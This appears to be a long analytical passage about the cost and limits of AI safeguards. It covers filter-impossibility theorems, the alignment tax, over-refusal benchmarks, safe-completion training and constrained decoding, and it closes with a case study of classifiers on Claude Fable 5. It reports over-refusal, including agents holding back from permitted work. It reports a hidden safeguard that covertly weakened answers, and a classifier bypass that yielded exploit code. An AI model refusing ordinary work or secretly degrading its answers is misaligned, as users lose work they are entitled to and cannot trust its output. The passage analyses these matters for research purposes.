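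"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" concludes that an AI system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". It adds that if a filter were as powerful as the model, the developer would have to align the filter too, and might as well use it in place of the model.

### How much the proof rules out

The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that every model is one of them, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs behaves in a contrived way. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which a flaw that had looked artificial cost users over $60 million. That is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but we can't infer from it how often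 real filters will fail.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object to the theorem about answers because it needs a standard of harm that the filter cannot compute, and because the model in the proof can give harmful answers to innocent prompts. Such a model already fails their completeness requirement, that a system behaves as specified when nobody attacks it.

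Villa and colleagues also prove that separating the two jobs can work in principle. If one system proposes answers that meet one requirement, and a second reliably rejects those that break another, the remaining answers meet both. This assumes that a reliable second system exists, which is the point in dispute. They expect the second system to be about as complex as the first, and cite Ball and colleagues for the view that this may be inevitable. Their reply is therefore a stronger defence of separate components than of simple ones.

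A more general reply is that worst-case hardness says little about average performance. Factoring large numbers is hard in the worst case, for example, but half of all whole numbers are even and anyone can find a factor of those. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows what an average-case guarantee can look like for an agent that takes $H$ steps. If a developer sets the threshold on known violations so that the chance of missing one is at most $\delta/H$ per step, the expected share of unsafe runs is at most

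$$H \times \frac{\delta}{H} = \delta$$

For 20 steps and a limit of 1%, the filter could miss at most 0.05% of violations at each step. The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble those used to set the threshold, and attackers have a strong incentive to produce cases that don't. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research has to bound worst outcomes, so the few failures in a test matter more than the average score.

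The average-case reply is therefore strong for accidents and casual misuse, but weaker for skilled attackers, who search for the worst cases. The hours that Anthropic's paid attackers needed are better evidence than the theorem of how long that search takes.

Experiments on whether harm can reach zero are less informative. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that harmful output fell as filters used more computation but levelled off above zero. They used keywords to identify harm, so some of the remainder may be mislabelled harmless text. They also argue that training usually makes harmful outputs less likely without making them impossible. This is true, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives a similar limit from Gödel's incompleteness theorem,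 and it too concerns guarantees more than failure rates.

### Is judging easier than generating?

If judging is easier than generating, a modest filter could guard a much stronger model. In cryptography, for example, forging a digital signature is practically impossible but checking one is easy, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains. Similarly, an Anthropic exchange classifier built on the small Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded the much more capable Claude Opus 4.

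Harm usually has no exact test, though, unlike the validity of a signature. Ball and colleagues agree that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Their difficult example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. A filter could interpret every sentence correctly and still miss the exclusion. Instructions for a weapon are closer to the easy case, because a reader with the right knowledge can recognise them from the text. The GPQA result suggests that it is harder to recognise when advanced chemistry is harmless.

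Some evidence also supports training judges separately. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models, which score answers during RLHF, did not consistently match those trained on one objective when they were trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. A separate judge may therefore be more accurate, even if it needs much of the same knowledge.

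### What training can select from

The same dependence on capability appears when developers control outputs through training. They want to raise an average safety score without moving the model too far from its original behaviour, because large changes can damage its other abilities. Researchers measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D$, which is zero if the model's output probabilities don't change. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest score possible for each value of $D$, where earlier work had only an upper bound that no method could reach. For small changes, a standard approximation is

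$$\text{gain} \approx s\sqrt{2D}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the score across the answers that the original model would give. If all of those answers are about equally safe, $s$ is near zero and training has little to select from. A more capable model helps if it more often produces answers that are both safe and useful.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) found such a limit in practice. On prompts that test safety, over 30% of answers received the lowest helpfulness score, and generating 64 answers per prompt instead of 16 did not raise the best achievable score. But the paper attributes this limit to the prompts, so a more capable model might not remove it.

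*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that training that made agents safer tended to make them less helpful, and a linear relationship explained 77% of the variation. None of its four starting models was near the state of the art. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model safer than existing defences did at similar helpfulness, so better training methods can evidently improve the trade-off without a more capable model.

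### How much capability is enough?

Better output control requires better generation models, but only up to a point. In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards a topic or tone with a single learned layer, similar in form to the probe that now detects requests about weapons. Better training methods explain some of the progress since then, but much of it must come from the far more capable underlying model. Anthropic also needed a capable model to write the classifiers' training examples.

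However, a classifier doesn't need to be as capable as the model it guards. How capable it must be depends on how hard it is to distinguish harmful requests from the harmless ones users send. A small model is enough for most conversations but may not be for graduate chemistry. As models improve, experts will probably bring them harder questions, so a classifier that stays the same could produce more false positives every year. Developers can first give the classifier better examples of harmless expert work, which is likely to be cheaper than building a larger one. Once that stops helping, they will need a more capable classifier or a better way to use what the main model has already learned.

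## Do output constraints make a model's answers worse?

A classifier outside the model can block an answer, but it doesn't change the answers it lets through. Safety training and decoding rules act on every answer, so they could make a model worse at mathematics or writing even on harmless requests. If that damage were large and unavoidable, raising $b$, the share of harmful requests blocked, would also raise $e$, the error rate on honest ones. Experiments have found such losses, some very large, but most of the largest were due to crude methods.

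### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses through safety or instruction training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it, in 2021. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human preferences and found that it got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the later training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a broader study by Lin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) caused similar losses. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the parameters from before and after the training,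 but a slight loss remained.

Reasoning models revived the question because they have more capability to lose. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, with five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They compared DirectRefusal, a set in which every response has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, with SafeChain, a set in which the responses contain long reasoning about the request. They then measured accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and counted harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

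| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than the 23 points that reasoning training had added. Its 1,000 examples of brief, identical reasoning probably trained the model to cut its reasoning short on every subject. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left far more harmful answers.

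Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results on other models suggest that losing accuracy does not always make a model safer. On LIMO32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain reduced GPQA accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a DeepSeek model, SafeChain reduced accuracy by only 1 point, but it reduced harmful answers by only about 9 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that the accuracy loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the model's own output.

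The harm measure is also rather broad. It counts a request for a Spanish swear word as harmful, though refusing that request protects hardly anyone. So the experiment shows that a narrow set of refusals can badly damage a reasoning model, but not how much capability a developer must give up to prevent serious harm.

### Can developers avoid it?

Later methods build on the idea that unfamiliar training examples make a model's answers worse. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), researchers steer a model towards refusing, have it write its own safety examples, and train it on them. The paper reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. During safety training, another method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) started earlier, adding synthetic texts about AI behaviour to the pre-training data, and found only a marginal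 effect on general capability.

The strongest claim comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who say that their method effectively eliminates the tax on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. They define it as

$$\mathcal{T}_r = \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_r$ is the model's average score on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ is its parameters before safety training and $\theta$ is its parameters afterwards. The method trains on safety and reasoning examples together. At each step, training computes a direction $g_s$ in which to move the parameters for safety, and a direction $g_r$ for reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$ is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety direction:

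$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Suppose the model had only two parameters, with $g_r = (0, 1)$ and $g_s = (3, -1)$. The safety step would undo some of the reasoning step, so the method changes $g_s$ to $(3, 0)$, which keeps most of its length. But if $g_s$ were $(1, -3)$, only $(1, 0)$ would remain, and the model would learn much less about safety from that step. Sun and colleagues therefore select the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety direction.

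This protects reasoning only approximately. The guarantee leaves out effects proportional to the square of the step size, which are tiny in one step but can add up over many, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training examples. The definition of the tax is a bigger problem. Because the model also practises mathematics and coding, it could gain 5 points from the practice, lose 4 from the safety training, and still show a tax of zero. A fairer baseline would be the same model given the same practice but no safety examples. Sun and colleagues use that baseline to derive the effect of a single step, but not to define the tax.

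Still, a developer that wants a safe model that reasons as well as the original may not care what caused the lost points. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a crude method caused the 31-point loss and that a careful developer can keep the loss small.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its knowledge and still become less useful if it declines harmless requests. Two benchmarks measure this over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 similar prompts that really are unsafe. OR-Bench is larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones, plus a smaller set of harmful prompts. Without the harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on either benchmark.

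These tests help check what safety training has taught a model. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two safety-trained versions of a small DeepSeek model. Both always responded safely when the harmful request was explicit. When they had to infer the harmful purpose from scattered information, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe. The paper, which also used XSTest, warns that stronger safety training may make a model less willing to answer harmless requests. Training can therefore make a model more sensitive to dangerous-looking text without making it much better at recognising danger.

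Developers report that their models rarely refuse ordinary requests. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%, or 2,300 and 500 refusals per million requests. If each refusal does a tenth of a unit of harm, as assumed earlier, the difference is 180 units. That is noticeable but well below the 500 units saved by halving the error rate in the worked example.

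Refusal rates are far higher where harmless and harmful requests look alike. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on benign, borderline and dual-use biological research prompts. Overall, the models refused 30.2% of the prompts and gave only partial help on another 15.8%. Some of those refusals may have been appropriate, but three models refused more than half of the benign prompts, which the benchmark's designers had written as legitimate research requests.

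GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones. If it were responding to risk, it should have refused more of the borderline prompts. The pattern came from four subfields that involve biological design, which suggests that the system was reacting to the subject more than to the danger. GPT-5.5 is available only as a service, so separate filters may have caused some of the refusals. A single refusal rate is also a poor way to rank models, because a model that refuses 30% of all prompts could be refusing the most dangerous 30% or a random 30%.

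Agents also tend to be too cautious. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models decide whether an agent should go ahead with an action at work or hold back. Across 30 model configurations, they held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, but proceeded in only 1.0% of those where they should have held back. About half of the 106 scenarios were built to provoke excessive caution, so the 28.1% is a poor estimate of how often models would wrongly hold back in ordinary work. The imbalance is still informative, because the benchmark also includes scenarios built to provoke recklessness, and the models rarely acted recklessly in those. On this test, better judgement about when to proceed would prevent many more of these models' mistakes than further caution would.

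### Judging the answer instead of the request

Much over-refusal comes from training a model to make a yes-or-no decision about the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI replaced this approach in GPT-5. In one example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full but flatly refused the second because its wording suggested a worse intention, even though the details would have been equally dangerous in both answers.

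Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose among answering fully, giving general guidance without operational details, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering something safe that serves the user's underlying goal. The table applies the formula to invented scores.

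| Response to a dual-use request | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from compensating for a severe violation. The bare refusal also scores low, which encourages better answers. One weakness of the product, shown in the last row, is that a minor violation can raise the score if it makes the answer much more helpful.

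Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, although those models differ in many other ways. They graded answers automatically on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written which answer.

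| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model with safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Helpfulness therefore rose substantially without a loss of safety. Unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. In a separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair showed a more modest improvement on the same prompts, with equal safety and a gain in helpfulness of about half a point on a four-point scale.

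The win rates probably overstate the gain for honest users. In the automatic grading of the controlled pair, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and dual-use ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and an answer with safety information scores 2, so a model can improve its score just by explaining its refusals. The controlled model was also slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mostly mild, and the product reward would penalise mild failures only lightly.

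A developer can also improve a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes, so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives. This approach should be easier to control, but it doesn't help somebody whose request the model should not have refused.

### The part that better training can't remove

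Some over-refusal would remain even with perfect judgement of the text. Suppose that $n$ honest users and $m$ attackers send exactly the same words, that refusing an honest user costs $c$, and that answering an attacker does $s$ units of harm. If the system answers with probability $q$ and refuses otherwise, the expected cost is

$$q\,ms + (1-q)\,nc \;\geq\; \min(ms,\; nc)$$

Suppose 1,000 honest users and one attacker send the same request. If refusing an honest user causes a loss of $c = 0.1$ and answering the attacker causes a loss of $s = 1{,}000$, then answering everyone causes a total loss of 1,000 and refusing everyone causes a total loss of 100. No classifier or training method that sees only the words can get the loss below 100 by choosing between answering and refusing.

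Safe-completions can improve on refusals because a partial answer can still help honest users while limiting the harm. If general guidance gives honest users 60% of what they wanted and does 2% of the harm, the total loss is 60 units, with 40 from honest users and 20 from the attacker. The benefit depends on the subject. Partial answers work well when most honest users need the principles and only attackers need the details. They work badly for professionals such as licensed pyrotechnicians, who already know the principles. To serve these users, the developer needs to know who is asking, and a model can't provide that information by getting better at reading the request.

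### Rules that allow only valid tokens

Decoding rules restrict which tokens the software may pick. Their main use is to make output readable by other programs, often in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. At each step, the software sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the others:

$$p_{\text{mask}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]}{Z_t}$$

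Here $Z_t$ is the total probability of the valid tokens. This guarantees that the finished text has the right form, but it can distort the choice of content, because the software checks only whether a token can lead to a valid text, not how likely it is to do so.

Suppose an answer must begin with token A, which the model gives a probability of 0.9, or token B, with 0.1. Only 1% of the continuations after A are valid, weighted by their probability, while all of those after B are. The model by itself would thus produce a valid answer beginning with A with probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, and one beginning with B with probability 0.1. Among valid answers, the share beginning with A should be

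$$\frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.1} \approx 8\%$$

But both tokens pass the check at the first step, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. Masking then forces every answer that began with A into the 1% of continuations that fit the constraint.

| Method | Valid, begins with A | Valid, begins with B | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.9% | 10% | 89.1% |
| Masking | 90% | 10% | 0% |
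| Correct sampling | 8% | 92% | 0% |

Masking therefore picks A about eleven times as often as it should. The simplest correct method is to generate answers freely and discard the invalid ones. This would take about nine attempts per valid answer here, and could take millions for long texts with strict rules.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed ASAp, an approximation that requires less computation. It samples repeatedly and uses the dead ends it has found to lower the probability of beginnings that rarely lead to valid text. In their tests on code and other structured text, the model often assigned higher probability to ASAp's outputs than to those from plain masking. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a method that learns a correction in advance from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per set of rules. The method uses the state of the parser, the program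 that already tracks which tokens are valid.

### What formatting really costs

The distortion is real but explains little of the damage that experiments have attributed to constrained output. The best-known of these experiments, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), compared free text with several kinds of structured output on five models and found that stricter formats generally led to worse reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76% in free text to 49% when the prompt specified JSON fields. But on tasks such as choosing among 49 diagnoses, a strict format sometimes helped, probably because it ruled out answers that weren't on the list.

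GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode produced the most striking result, on a task that required joining the last letters of several names, because it always put the answer before the reasoning. The model therefore had to answer before it could work through the problem. Claude 3 Haiku also fell from 87% to 23% on GSM8K, which may be because its output was unreadable. Tam and colleagues reported that 60% of its JSON answers on that task had formatting errors. Such errors can't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss on GSM8K, since almost all of its JSON was readable. Neither GSM8K result involved masking, because the prompt only asked for the format.

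Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software and so has an interest in the answer. He pointed out that the prompts for free and structured output differed, and that one JSON prompt never mentioned JSON or the required fields. When he tested Llama 3 8B with better prompts, structured output did slightly better than free output on all three reasoning tasks.

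| Task | Free output | Structured output |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The criticism of the prompts is convincing. The gains are less convincing, since 4 points on the 150 last-letter questions is only six questions. They are better evidence that structure needn't hurt performance than that it helps. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, an independent re-examination, accepted that the original study had major flaws but still concluded that structure can hurt performance.

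Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, settled much of this by separating the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models with no format request, with a format request, and with the same request plus masking. Requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Most of the structured answers were also shorter than the free ones, and the models were most likely to go from a correct answer to a wrong one when the length changed a lot. This suggests that the format left less room for reasoning or changed the reasoning itself.

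If so, letting the model reason first should help. When models answered freely and then converted the answer in a second step, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in 2. Three of the four commercial models tested showed almost no loss when only the prompt asked for the format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when masking forced it to use XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation, which it didn't do with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developer had trained it for JSON only.

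Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that how much a format constraint lowers accuracy depends on how much spare capacity the model has. On hard mathematics, a detailed JSON format did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy, but it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.7% to 52.5%. Spare capacity doesn't explain that difference very well, because the two models were almost equally accurate without the format, and Haiku lost most of its points by running out of tokens before finishing. GPT-4o-mini is a better example, because it lost 28 points even with a much larger token limit. Even the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, although that is a difference of only seven problems out of 133.

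Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model in JSON, with or without masking. This is probably because they asked for two fields, reasoning and answer, while Fan's instructions ran to 1,774 characters and required several kinds of analysis. When Fan let the weaker models reason freely before formatting, they recovered about 80% or more of what they had lost. A developer can thus avoid most of this loss by asking for less structure, or by asking for it after the model has reasoned.

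### When a mask can't hurt, and when it hides a mistake

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking a final answer can't reduce accuracy under fairly mild conditions. The prompt, the required format and the model's reasoning must stay the same, and the rules must allow the correct answer $Y^*$. Then

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\geq\; P(Y^*)$$

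because no $Z_t$ can exceed 1. In tests on ten open models, masking that combined a format with basic facts about the answer, such as its length, consistently beat free decoding with the same prompt. The facts were worth up to 17.4 percentage points. Some of that gain is information that the developer has supplied, but it costs almost nothing to add.

This is consistent with the example with tokens A and B. If the correct answer begins with B, the model produces it 10% of the time both without a constraint and with masking. By this measure masking does no harm, although correct sampling would have reached 92%. The proof also counts an unreadable answer as wrong, which is reasonable for software that needs a readable one.

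Rules about the reasoning itself can make a model's answers worse, because they can exclude the steps that lead to the right answer. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, forcing models to begin with a standard phrase about thinking step by step generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model's accuracy fell from 50% to 38% when it had to review its own work in a fixed structure, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

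Counting every failure equally also hides a safety risk of masking. Without a constraint, 89% of the outputs in the example are visibly broken, so a program can reject them and try again. With masking, none are visibly broken, but nine in ten come from the path that almost never led to a valid answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies this "wrong answer, valid schema" problem as the main concern for small models. If the output is a bank transfer or a dose, an error message is much safer than a wrong answer in the correct format.

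A mask that bars dangerous words would have the same problem. It can guarantee that the words never appear, but it may block the natural ending of a sentence the model has already started, and whatever the model writes instead will look like an ordinary answer. Nguyen and colleagues have run only a preliminary experiment on filtering prohibited content this way. Until there is better evidence, a developer who needs such a rule would do better to discard the whole answer and generate another than to force the model to finish the first.

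## What did the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 cost its users?

Outsiders can rarely separate the drawbacks of a safeguard from the effects of other differences between two models. In June 2026, Anthropic made this easier by releasing one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strict classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. Any large difference between their results on the same task should therefore come from the safeguards.

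### Fallback and the safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. The system sends flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, and tells the user. Anthropic argued that this is a far better experience than a refusal. But fallback was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. Software using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless its developer had turned fallback on, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

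Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, while Fable 5 diverted most requests on biology and chemistry. Anthropic worried about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, and about how good its models had become at real scientific work. In one test, its models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

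Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As the margin grows, the share of harmless requests flagged rises quickly. In the earlier invented example with bell curves three standard deviations apart, catching 95% of the harmful questions meant flagging 9% of the harmless ones. Catching 99% would mean flagging 25%, and catching 99.9% would mean flagging 54%.

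The margin also reduces what an attacker gains from a small success, because someone who barely gets past the classifier can get answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. The protection looked strong at launch. Anthropic reported that one of its outside partners found Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that over 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some security experts warned the safeguards might not be sufficient.

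### What independent testers measured

Anthropic estimated that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a session has 20 requests and flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests. That is roughly five times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's CBRN classifiers flagged in December 2025.

Flags depend on the subject, though, so they are far from independent. A molecular biologist could see a fallback in every session, while a lawyer might never see one. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release and recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam and 2% on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' test of ordinary professional work.

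What a flag costs also depends on what happens next. Suppose the classifiers flag a fraction $r$ of tasks, and that on those tasks Fable 5 would succeed at a rate $a_F$ and Opus 4.8 at a rate $a_O$. Then

$$\text{cost of refusing} = r\,a_F, \qquad \text{cost of fallback} = r\,(a_F - a_O)$$

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the model scored 93.18% with fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. Refusals therefore lowered its score by 37.6 points, while fallback can't have lowered it by more than 6.8, since the maximum score is 100%. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes the refusals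 as concentrated in questions related to biology and cybersecurity, so they would have little effect on an index with few such questions.

Mythos 5 shows how Fable 5 would have performed without its classifiers, at least on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The scores, which R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system card, were 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards removed 3.7 of the 5.3 points by which Fable 5 would have beaten Opus 4.8. Users who paid twice Opus 4.8's token price to do this kind of work with Fable 5 got less than a third of the improvement.

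The results of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, are harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted, and 22.0% overall. It also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which is inconsistent with those pass rates because the overall rate would then be 21.0%.

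*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, reports results for 109 tasks. If Fable 5 passed 21 of 92 tasks alone and 3 of 17 with fallback, it passed 24 of 109 overall, which matches all three published rates. Fallback would then have affected about 16% of the scored tasks, and the 35% figure would have to refer to something else. The pass rate with fallback would also be based on only 17 tasks, so one more pass would have raised it from 17.6% to 23.5%, above the 22.8% rate without fallback.

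Another safeguard, data retention, prevented some testing. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to find attacks spread across many requests. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms because they would have exposed its private questions.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5's original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, also described a safeguard that would "not be visible to the user". It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. The system would make Fable 5's own answers less useful, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activations, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up developers who would build similarly risky systems without comparable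 safeguards.

Anthropic expected its covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (Willison, 2026). That is a far smaller share than the biology filter affected, but the limits caused far more anger. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters but said he could no longer trust the model in his own field. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.

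A hidden safeguard disrupts users' work more than its trigger rate suggests, because they have to consider whether it was involved whenever an answer looks odd. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the system card, considers what would happen if people worried about 3% of queries, a hundred times as many as the safeguard affected. If checking a suspicious answer is even 1% as disruptive as receiving a weakened one, the checking alone causes as much disruption as the weakened answers. The post concludes that a visible fallback would be less disruptive even if it triggered ten times as often.

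Hiding when a filter has fired prevents attackers from using it to test different wordings. But honest users can't tell that it fired either, nor can researchers who want to know whether a wrong answer reflects the model's ability.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. In the revised system card, Anthropic describes a visible fallback to an Opus model instead.

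Claims that Anthropic still secretly weakens answers are unproven. In its November help page for the later models Opus 5 and 5.5, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic promises that "all fallbacks are transparent", with a notice and a label on the answer. Strictly, this promise covers only switches between models, and the hidden safeguard of June didn't switch models. An outsider would also struggle to test for hidden weakening, because a deliberately poor answer looks much like an ordinary mistake.

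### The suspension and the July classifier

The greatest single harm to users was losing access to Fable 5 after a reported bypass of its classifiers. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals but couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

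According to Anthropic, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from this. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The bypass unlocked only behaviour that Fable 5 blocked as a precaution and that was probably harmless. In the harm formula, $s$ was close to zero. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison with named models is the right kind of evidence for it. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed rating jailbreaks partly by how much they add to what a user can already do with existing tools. The Amazon bypass would score low on that measure.

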